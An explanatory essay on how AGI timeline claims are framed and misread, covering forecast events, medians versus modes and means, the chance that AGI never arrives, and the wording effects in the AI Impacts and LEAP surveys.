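# How AGI timeline claims are stated and understood in public debate

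## What a claim about the arrival of AGI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. In the field, a timeline is a person's or group's view of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. AI company executives, academic researchers, professional forecasters and critics of the industry all publish timelines. As of late 2026, their dates range from 2027 to the next century.

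Such claims take very different forms. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" (quoted by the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked and revised, reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence". Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, summarises the sceptics' case as reasons to think AGI "could still be decades away".

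Each of the three claims has five parts, some of which may be unstated: an event, a date or range of dates, a probability, the conditions under which the forecast holds, and the evidence for it. Amodei describes the event fairly clearly and gives a narrow range of dates. He states the probability only as "most likely", though a month later he added that the event would almost certainly happen no later than 2030. He also said it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, so the forecast depends on somebody spending the money. The survey figure has a defined event and an exact probability, since a median is a 50% point, but people usually repeat it without conditions, and the only evidence behind it is the respondents' judgement. "Decades away" could mean twenty years or eighty, and nobody has attached a probability to it, but it comes with the most detailed reasons. Hastings-Woodhouse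 reports the sceptics' arguments that AI tests measure the skills that are easiest to measure, that tasks simple for people remain hard for machines, and that scientific discovery takes more than reasoning.

A forecast of 10 November 2026 has all five parts. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They defined its arrival as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than keep the best human researchers and have no AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice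 its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. A reader can dispute any one of these parts and still accept the others.

The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, is "AGI 2027". Benaich scores his own predictions every year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that this prediction doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear what Benaich will score it against.

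### AGI and its rival terms

Hastings-Woodhouse quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Human-level AI is a looser name for roughly the same thing. The research group AI Impacts uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same surveys, full automation of labour is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. Ord's Forethought essay uses the term for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with ours. Superintelligence usually means AI that does nearly everything better than people.

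The AI Futures Project prefers narrower milestones. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as one that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi writes that people also use "timelines" to mean the time until AI has some effect in the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, or until everyone is dead.

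Ord thinks the term AGI is useful even though it is loose, while some commentators conclude that its looseness makes it useless. He compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a distant mountain. From the valley, they can use the cloud as a landmark and pack ropes for it, but once they are in the mist, it is hard to say whether they have entered the cloud. He thinks AI has reached the edge of the mist, since an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher but calls the matter debatable. If he is right, definitions matter more now than they did when everyone placed AGI decades away, because whether a forecast has already come true can now depend on the definition used.

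### A date as a spread of belief

Almost everyone who forecasts AGI carefully has a probability distribution, a spread of belief over all the possible arrival dates, including never. One can picture it as a hundred counters laid out along a calendar, each worth one percentage point.

Before the November update, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s best-known author, gave a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Forethought reads it, he put a 28% probability on this happening within the current US presidential term, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after that and 24% on a later date. His median, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of it having happened, was 2030. His 80% interval, which runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance, was from 2027 to some time after 2050.

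So a median of 2030 means he thought AGI was about as likely as not to arrive by 2030. It does not mean he expected it in that year. He considered 2028 the single most likely year, and he would have had no reason to be surprised if 2030 had passed without AGI.

A group's median can mean two things. It may be the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order, or the 50% point of a single curve that combines everyone's distributions. In either case, the group's members may disagree greatly.

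### How the dates come about

Surveys of researchers are the broadest source. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of people who had presented work at the leading AI conferences and combined their answers into a single curve. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The two events sound similar, but the wording of a survey question can change the answer by decades. The respondents know how to build AI, but that doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting it.

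An expert panel is a smaller group that answers repeated rounds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP, which it surveys alongside superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. According to Lee, the survey first defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median forecast for its arrival was 2050. The institute's own account, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), shows that this median covers only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100.

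On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, each question has resolution criteria, the written tests by which the site will judge the answer. Members of the public enter and revise their own probabilities, and the site combines them into an estimate that can change from day to day. Within five years, the site's average forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues stress that all of these methods share a weakness. No AGI forecast has yet come due in a way that would let anyone check whether events these groups give a 50% chance happen about half the time.

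Quantitative models start from a measured trend and calculate when it will cross a threshold. The AI Futures Project long relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In its simplest form the sum is:

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

To illustrate with round numbers, going from a one-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings. That is 44 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 60 months if it doubles every five and a half. At the slower rate, reaching a threshold of three working years takes 69 months.

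Forecasters argue over these inputs and revise them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four and cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. These changes, together with newer data, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's full model is more elaborate, but the choice of threshold remains a judgement. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They turned to other measures, including how much AI speeds up software engineers.

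A model can also produce forecasts that are wrong despite assigning them high probability. Three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of this model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be as fast as the report implied for November.

The last kind of source is the personal statement. Executives may know of unpublished results, but they seldom explain how those results led them to a date, and they may want the date to influence people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

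Critics make personal statements too, and some cite data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the time-horizon trend comes from tidy test problems. He writes that figures from inside OpenAI show the length of real research tasks its AI could finish grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than short-timeline forecasts require.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the finding favors his view, though he also rates his own forecasts as too slow. The results are a reason to take company leaders' short-range forecasts seriously, but weaker support for their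 AGI dates, since a group can be right about next year's models and still wrong about how far off AGI is.

### The spread of dates in late 2026

METR's report prompted a round of forecast revisions in November. Eli Lifland moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. In an interview, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of superintelligence within a year (discussed in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). On 27 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose forecast dates are much later (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

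| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | Date or probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, if no deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if no slowdown (Patel's wording) | thezvi |
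| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, with no test given | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", on set tests that include robotics | October 2032 | Metaculus question list |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Forethought |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
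| LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | AI above the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Lee |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines able to carry out every occupation | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

Part of this spread arises because the forecast events cover different amounts of human work, from that of one kind of research worker to all human labour. Some also comes from the age of the forecasts, since the 2023 respondents answered when most of the systems that have changed other people's forecasts did not yet exist. The rest is real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

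### Why the form matters

The conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil shows how a date can mislead listeners who don't know which event it refers to. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, so the thirteen-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. Patel then compared them on one event, an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Both accepted that this difference was not huge and that even the lower figure called for a serious plan.

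The same effect can arise from one person's forecast. Ord notes that his own probability distribution makes both of these statements true: someone worried about AI might say that the world could be transformed within a few years, and someone more conservative might say that ten to twenty years is likelier than a few.

Conversely, people can agree on a claim about timelines and disagree about what to do. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both endorse the sentence "AI may surpass every human expert before 2029", and a newspaper reader would take them for allies. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

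## How one year is drawn from a wide range of dates

People often give a date for AGI without saying whether it is a median. The same forecast can give very different years, depending on which point of the probability distribution the speaker picks.

People who follow AI say things like "I have a two-year AGI timeline". Koby Lewis, in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, at first assumed such numbers were averages. Lewis then realized that an average doesn't work if AGI might never arrive, and guessed that most speakers mean the median. A reader replied that they usually think of the single most likely date, which tends to be earlier than the median.

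Some speakers may not know whether the year they give is a median, a most likely date or something else. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) describe asking software developers how long a programming task would take, and then what their answers meant. Of the developers, 37% had assumed that nothing unexpected would go wrong, 27% had given the most likely time, 9% had given a time that was very likely to be enough, and only 5% had given the median. The other 22% didn't know what they had meant, although all of them made such predictions regularly. People who publish AGI forecasts generally define their terms more carefully, but a year someone mentions in an interview may not be a median.

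### Mode, median, mean and percentile

Suppose a forecaster's belief about when AGI will arrive is a lognormal distribution with a median of six years from now and a sigma of 1. The logarithm of the waiting time then follows a bell curve, so moving one standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the wait by a fixed factor, which is about 2.72 when sigma is 1. The forecaster therefore sees roughly a two-thirds chance that the wait will be between 2.2 years (6 ÷ 2.72) and 16.3 years (6 × 2.72).

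The numbers are invented, but the lopsided shape is typical. AGI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive centuries from now, so the curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. In his Forethought essay, Ord shows distributions that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. All three have this shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlap a good deal even though their medians are very different.

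The mode is the point where the curve is highest. For a lognormal distribution with median m, the mode is m × e^(−σ²), which here comes to 2.2 years. The chance that AGI will have arrived by then is only 16%. If the forecaster counts in whole years, the third year is the most likely one, but the chance that AGI arrives in that year is only about 11%.

The median, or 50% point, is six years by assumption. To find the mean, the forecaster multiplies every possible wait by its probability and adds up the results. This gives m × e^(σ²/2), or 9.9 years. Very late dates raise the mean but not the median, which would stay at six years even if some of the probability moved from year 30 to year 300.

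A percentile is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches a given percentage, and the median is the 50th percentile. In the example, the 10th percentile is 1.7 years and the 90th is 21.6 years. The range between them is the forecaster's 80% interval.

| Summary of the same belief | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.7 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.2 | 16% |
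| Median | 6.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 9.9 | 69% |
| 90th percentile | 21.6 | 90% |

The forecaster could honestly report "two years", "six years" or "ten years". Three people who gave these answers on a conference panel would seem to disagree, but they might all hold the same belief.

The most likely value, the median and the mean suit different purposes. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with a record of 1,000 drives to work. The most likely time, 30 minutes, came within five minutes of the actual time in 36% of cases, more often than the median or the mean. But it was sometimes far too short, and the median had a smaller average error, at nine minutes against 11. The mean is the right choice for adding estimates together. If a company has four large projects, each with a most likely cost of $500 million, it should expect a total bill well above $2 billion, because overruns tend to be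 larger than savings. Similarly, a forecaster who adds up the most likely length of each stage on the way to AGI will usually get a date earlier than their own median for the whole process.

Percentiles can cause confusion because they can be counted in either direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a member of the team behind that scenario, suggested that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that description, there is an 80% chance that events will move more slowly, which puts the scenario at the 20th percentile of arrival dates. The same post said the team had kept the story centred on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, although his median had moved to 2028, and because changing the date would have been annoying.

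Forecasters who use a computer model have more numbers to choose from. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year and the median from the date the group's model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ significantly from the median of many simulated runs with varying inputs. The group's members then adjust the results for whatever they think the model leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than the model's for an Automated Coder, but a year and a half earlier for TED-AI, the more demanding milestone.

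### The chance that AGI never arrives

So far the forecaster in the example has been certain that AGI will arrive eventually. Lewis mentions two ways in which it might not: an unrelated catastrophe could come first, or governments could enforce a permanent ban. Suppose the forecaster now gives this a 10% chance and spreads the other 90% over the same curve as before. The sum for the mean becomes:

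mean wait = 0.9 × 9.9 years + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞

The mean would still be infinite if the chance of never were one in a million, since any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinite. If "never" is not treated as a length of time, the mean is undefined, because there is no number to multiply by the 10% chance of never.

A forecaster who wants to quote an average can leave out the futures without AGI and report the conditional mean, which is the average wait assuming AGI does arrive. In the example, it stays at 9.9 years however likely it is that AGI never arrives. So someone who is sure AGI will come and someone who thinks it almost certainly never will could both report a conditional mean of "ten years".

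The median is less affected, moving by less than a year to 6.9 years away. Because only 90% of the probability now lies on the curve, the chance of arrival reaches 50% where the original curve reached 55.6% (0.5 ÷ 0.9). The 80% interval no longer has an upper end, because the chance of arrival approaches 90% but never reaches it. If the chance that AGI never arrives were 50% or more, there would be no median date either. The mode would still be 2.2 years, so quoting it alone would not reveal the change.

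A median can be conditional too. The LEAP panel's median of 2050, for example, covers only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. If the panel's experts see any chance that it won't arrive before 2100, the date by which they give it an even chance overall is later than 2050. Lewis suggests accompanying the date with the chance that AGI never arrives, whenever that chance is large enough to matter.

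### How a date recedes

In the original example, which excludes the possibility that AGI never arrives, the forecaster gave a 24% chance of arrival in the first three years. If those years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining 76% must account for all the probability. Half of 76% is 38%, so the new median is where the original curve reached 24% + 38% = 62%, which is 8.2 years after the starting date.

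The forecaster once said "six years" and now says "another five". The median has moved from year 6 to year 8.2, although the forecaster's model has not changed. The calculation continues in the table.

| Years passed without AGI | Median, counted from the start | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

As long as AGI has not arrived, the median forecast stays five to seven years away for a decade, because each year without AGI rules out the earliest remaining dates and leaves the long tail. Once the peak of the curve has passed, however, the most likely arrival date is always the present. After three years, a forecaster who reports the mode would therefore say "any day now", while one who reports the median would say "five years".

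If the forecaster began with a 10% chance of never, six years without AGI would raise it to 18%.

A listener who hears "about six years" and then hears it again six years later may well suspect the forecaster of making excuses. The arithmetic shows that this suspicion can be unfair, but some forecasters whose dates move may still be making excuses. In practice, people also learn things between forecasts and change their models.

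The AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's past forecasts, which allow a rough test. In January 2025 his median for AGI was 2027, which the group counts as the middle of that year. A year later it was December 2030, a shift of about three and a half years. The median of a distribution shaped like the invented example, starting two and a half years away, would move by about eight months in a year without news. So most of the shift came from a change of mind. One reason Kokotajlo gave was an argument his colleagues had based on AI test results. He later remarked that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

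In the two years before that, from December 2022 to January 2025, his median stayed at 2027, although the passing of time alone would have pushed it later. Either he wasn't making this adjustment or the news was good enough to cancel it out. His dates moved earlier again in spring 2026, when the AI Futures Project brought his median for an Automated Coder forward by more than a year, a change that the passing of time alone could not have caused.

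### A published distribution

Ord bases his argument on Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution, which had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo has since revised it, but it remains a good example because he published the whole curve. The mode was 2028, yet the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. Someone summarizing this distribution in early 2026 could therefore have said "one year", "two years", "four years" or "more than 25 years".

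Kokotajlo's distribution had an even longer tail than the invented example. Its 90th percentile was at least six times as far away as its median, compared with 3.6 times in the example.

His median would move later in the same way. Suppose the current US presidential term, to which he gave 28%, ends in January 2029 without AGI, and he has learned nothing else. The 35% he gave the next term would then be 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49%, so his median would move from 2030 to early 2033.

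Ord asks which number could sum up this curve. The only feature that stands out is the peak, but Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably not have arrived by then. The median, four years, is better, but it leaves out the 10% chance that AGI arrives within a year and the 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord thinks a smart policymaker who talked it through with Kokotajlo would conclude that he has no idea when it will happen, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one in five chance it falls outside even that range. Ord grants that "no idea" understates the information in the curve, but he considers it a much better summary than "four years".

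### Ord's case for stating a range

Ord advises having "broad timelines" instead of short or long ones, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that the others see things more clearly. Second, many of those people have wide distributions themselves. Among the leading estimates from 2023 that the research group Epoch AI collected, none had an 80% interval of less than 50 years. Ord suggests that blending the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice.

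The first reason is weaker than it looks if people disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. Blending their dates would then mix answers to different questions. The three distributions from 2023 avoid this problem because they all concern the same event.

People with a wide distribution aren't obliged to state it in full, but Ord also argues that listeners misunderstand a single date. He believes almost everyone would hear "four years" as roughly three to five. Academics may hope that people take a named year as a median, he writes, but most take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. If the year passes without AGI, he thinks they will write off the speaker and perhaps the speaker's whole community. He expects some of this in 2027, since many news outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction.

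A forecast can miss its named year and still be roughly right about the pace of events. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had predicted. At that speed, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029, by which time anyone who had treated 2027 as a deadline would have dismissed the forecast.

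Ord cites no study of how people hear AGI dates. The nearest evidence comes from weather forecasting. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, a nationwide survey of the US public, found that most respondents shown a single-temperature forecast expected the actual temperature to fall within a range around it. This fits Ord's guess that people would hear "four years" as three to five, and is weak evidence against the idea that they hear an exact deadline. But people can check temperature forecasts against the weather every day and learn how large the errors usually are, and they have had no such practice with AGI. A range centred on the named year would still mislead them, because the real distribution stretches much further on the late side.

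Other research suggests that people put too much trust in a central figure. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen asked participants to make predictions from a frequency distribution. They preferred the middle values, which were the most likely, but still overestimated how likely those values were. A speaker who picks the most likely year may therefore be too confident in it even before stating it.

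Even people who know the statistics sometimes treat the median date as the estimate. A commenter on the Forethought essay had often heard good reasoners do this. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, described people who give up promising projects because the best results might not come until 2029. They seem to feel that work counts only if they finish it before the median date. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who discuss timelines constantly, and the general public is unlikely to do better.

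### Whether a wide range is any use

A range such as "between 2027 and some time after 2050" is little help to a planner unless it comes with probabilities, because different decisions depend on different points of the distribution. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe project managers who plan around the 50th percentile and set budgets at the 85th. An evaluation found that this made time and cost predictions more realistic, though the evaluation may have left out projects that failed completely. Similarly, a government could use the 10th percentile of an AGI forecast to decide when an emergency plan must be ready, and a later percentile to decide whether a ten-year training programme is worth starting.

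Ord applies this to writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of its value. He could not have worked out that figure from his median of 2038 alone. In the invented example, a five-year project has a 57% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, but someone who had heard only "two years" would probably never start it.

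The leader of PauseAI US instead argues that people should choose work that makes sense on almost any timeline and spend less time on forecasts. If every small revision to a forecast changes the plan, the plan is too fragile. One person who replied agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but insisted that narrower error bars would be "incredibly useful". They added that forecasts with an empirical basis had already drawn governments' attention to AGI despite their many other problems. This is a good argument for more research into timelines, but not for stating a narrower range than one believes.

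The public's reaction to a wide range is a more serious difficulty. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report an experiment in which software professionals compared four developers' predictions for the same piece of work. At least 70% rated the developer who said "between 900 and 1100 work hours" the most competent and the most trustworthy. The developer who said "between 500 and 1500" was the most likely to be right, but 55% rated that developer the least competent. Many participants also distrusted false precision, with 49% rating a prediction of exactly 1,020 hours the least trustworthy.

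The upper end of Kokotajlo's range was about 25 times as far away as the lower end, while the ends of the range that made the fourth developer look incompetent differed only by a factor of three. A forecaster who states a range as wide as Kokotajlo's will probably lose credibility to a rival who names a narrow one. The weather survey is more encouraging, because a significant majority of its respondents liked forecasts that expressed uncertainty. The two findings are consistent if people welcome a modest range and distrust a very wide one, but neither study was about AGI.

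Giving the median and the range together preserves more of the forecast than giving a single year. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast could have read: "AGI might come as early as 2027, it is as likely as not by 2030, and there is more than a one in ten chance that it won't have come by 2050." This is still short, and it gives planners three dates to work with.

A distribution over dates is still hard to check. A single year only looks easier, since a median of 2030 is compatible with there being no AGI in 2031. Forecasts can be compared, however, when they give probabilities for particular dates. If the current presidential term ends without AGI, a forecaster who gave a 90% chance of AGI by then will have given only 10% to what happened. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution gave that outcome 72%, so the result would favour him by about seven to one. Ord's distribution gave it roughly 90%, if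 one ignores the difference between his event and Kokotajlo's. That would favour Ord over Kokotajlo by only 1.25 to one, far too little to show whose distribution was better.

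## Which event the date refers to, and how the question is worded

Two of the dates given earlier, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour, come from one survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey ran in autumn 2023, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the wording of the questions still matters because AI Impacts has kept using it.

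The question about HLMI was answered by 1,714 people, and the one about full automation by 774. The survey team often randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question, so the 69-year gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But a journalist could accurately report either date from the paper as the researchers' forecast for machines that can do all human work.

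### Tasks and occupations

The HLMI question covered every task, and the full-automation question covered every occupation. Both required machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to leave out anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to judge only whether machines could do the work, even if nobody used them for it.

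The respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of occupations a 10% chance by 2037, and the gap grew to 69 years at the 50% point. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one complicated task, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi wondered whether the respondents really expected the world to have AI that was better at everything and do little with it for generations, even while AI was doing the AI research.

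Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording alone changed the answers. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Some respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and given the date when they expected employers to adopt the machines.

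The instruction about disruption probably explains little, since it would make a difference of decades only if respondents thought a lasting setback to science was quite likely. Thinking through particular jobs is a more plausible explanation, because someone who has just named the last occupation to be automated has the hardest case in mind when asked about all occupations. The answers give less support to the idea that respondents were thinking of physical work. The jobs they most often expected to be automated last were computer and mathematical ones, with 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

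The instruction about feasibility is easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation in this survey as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told to disregard deployment. If policy analysts can read adoption into the question, some respondents probably did too.

A forecaster can avoid this confusion by giving separate dates for capability and adoption. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI's arrival, and a 50% chance within ten. His estimates therefore imply that AI probably won't be doing half of these jobs until well after 2034.

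### How respondents give their answers

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. In the fixed-probability form, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year form, they estimated the chance of arrival by three points in time, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone with a settled probability distribution would describe the same curve either way.

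Respondents who filled in years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while those who filled in probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. This 17-year gap is slightly larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give for framing effects within one definition. One possible reason is that respondents take the dates on the form as a hint. If the form runs to 50 years, they may conclude that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait.

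The 2016 and 2022 surveys had shown the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which form gives more accurate answers, so they combined the two with equal weight, which gave 2047. If they had used only the fixed-probability form, they would have published a date of about 2040, even though the surveyed researchers' beliefs would have been the same.

To turn three points into a full curve, the team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a lopsided curve, much like the lognormal distribution in the previous section. They then averaged the curves:

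F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

F₁(t) is the probability the first respondent assigns to arrival by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published median is the year when F reaches 50%.

The choice of curve matters most for late dates. A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so this method excludes the possibility that AGI never arrives. It also extends people's forecasts into years they said nothing about. If a respondent gives chances of about 4%, 9% and 20% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, the fitted curve has a median roughly 150 years away, although this person may have no opinion beyond 50 years. The year 2116 was 93 years away when the survey ran, so for people who used the fixed-year form, a date that late depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

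In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and Adamczewski recommends quoting both points instead of a median year. Combining the answers makes sense if the gap between them is a framing effect, but if respondents had different events in mind, the combined curve averages answers to different questions. In either case, the commonly quoted 50% chance by 2047 falls to about 20% when the answers about occupations are included.

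### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median date had moved to 2042 for HLMI and to 2098 for full automation. The gap had narrowed from 69 years to 56, and the researchers still couldn't explain why it was so large. The HLMI date was 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, and barely moved over the next six years. Nearly all the change came after the launch of ChatGPT.

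The 2042 figure was new in September 2026, but it shows what respondents thought 21 months earlier, when none of them had seen the AI systems that companies would release in 2025 and 2026.

The sample has limits too. The team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After they removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 replies remained. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less in the venues where the survey finds people to invite.

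Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. A survey with more company researchers might therefore have produced an earlier date, though 25 interviews is a small sample and an earlier date would not necessarily be more accurate.

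### The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on LEAP, describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. In April and May 2026, they answered a question about AGI whose definition was much more detailed than the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

Under the full wording of the question, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the AI system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat the 90th percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost, judged by human performance in 2025.

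Almost every part of this definition can move the date. The 90th percentile professional is better than nine out of ten colleagues, but not the best in the field. Requiring "every" occupation is demanding, since a single difficult one can delay AGI for years. A system that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count, however capable it is. The definition leaves out physical tasks, which HLMI includes. HLMI must also be cheaper than human workers, while LEAP's AGI can be much more expensive.

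However, a footnote to the same post words the event differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is a different event from the one in the question, because the comparison is with the best human and there is no condition on cost.

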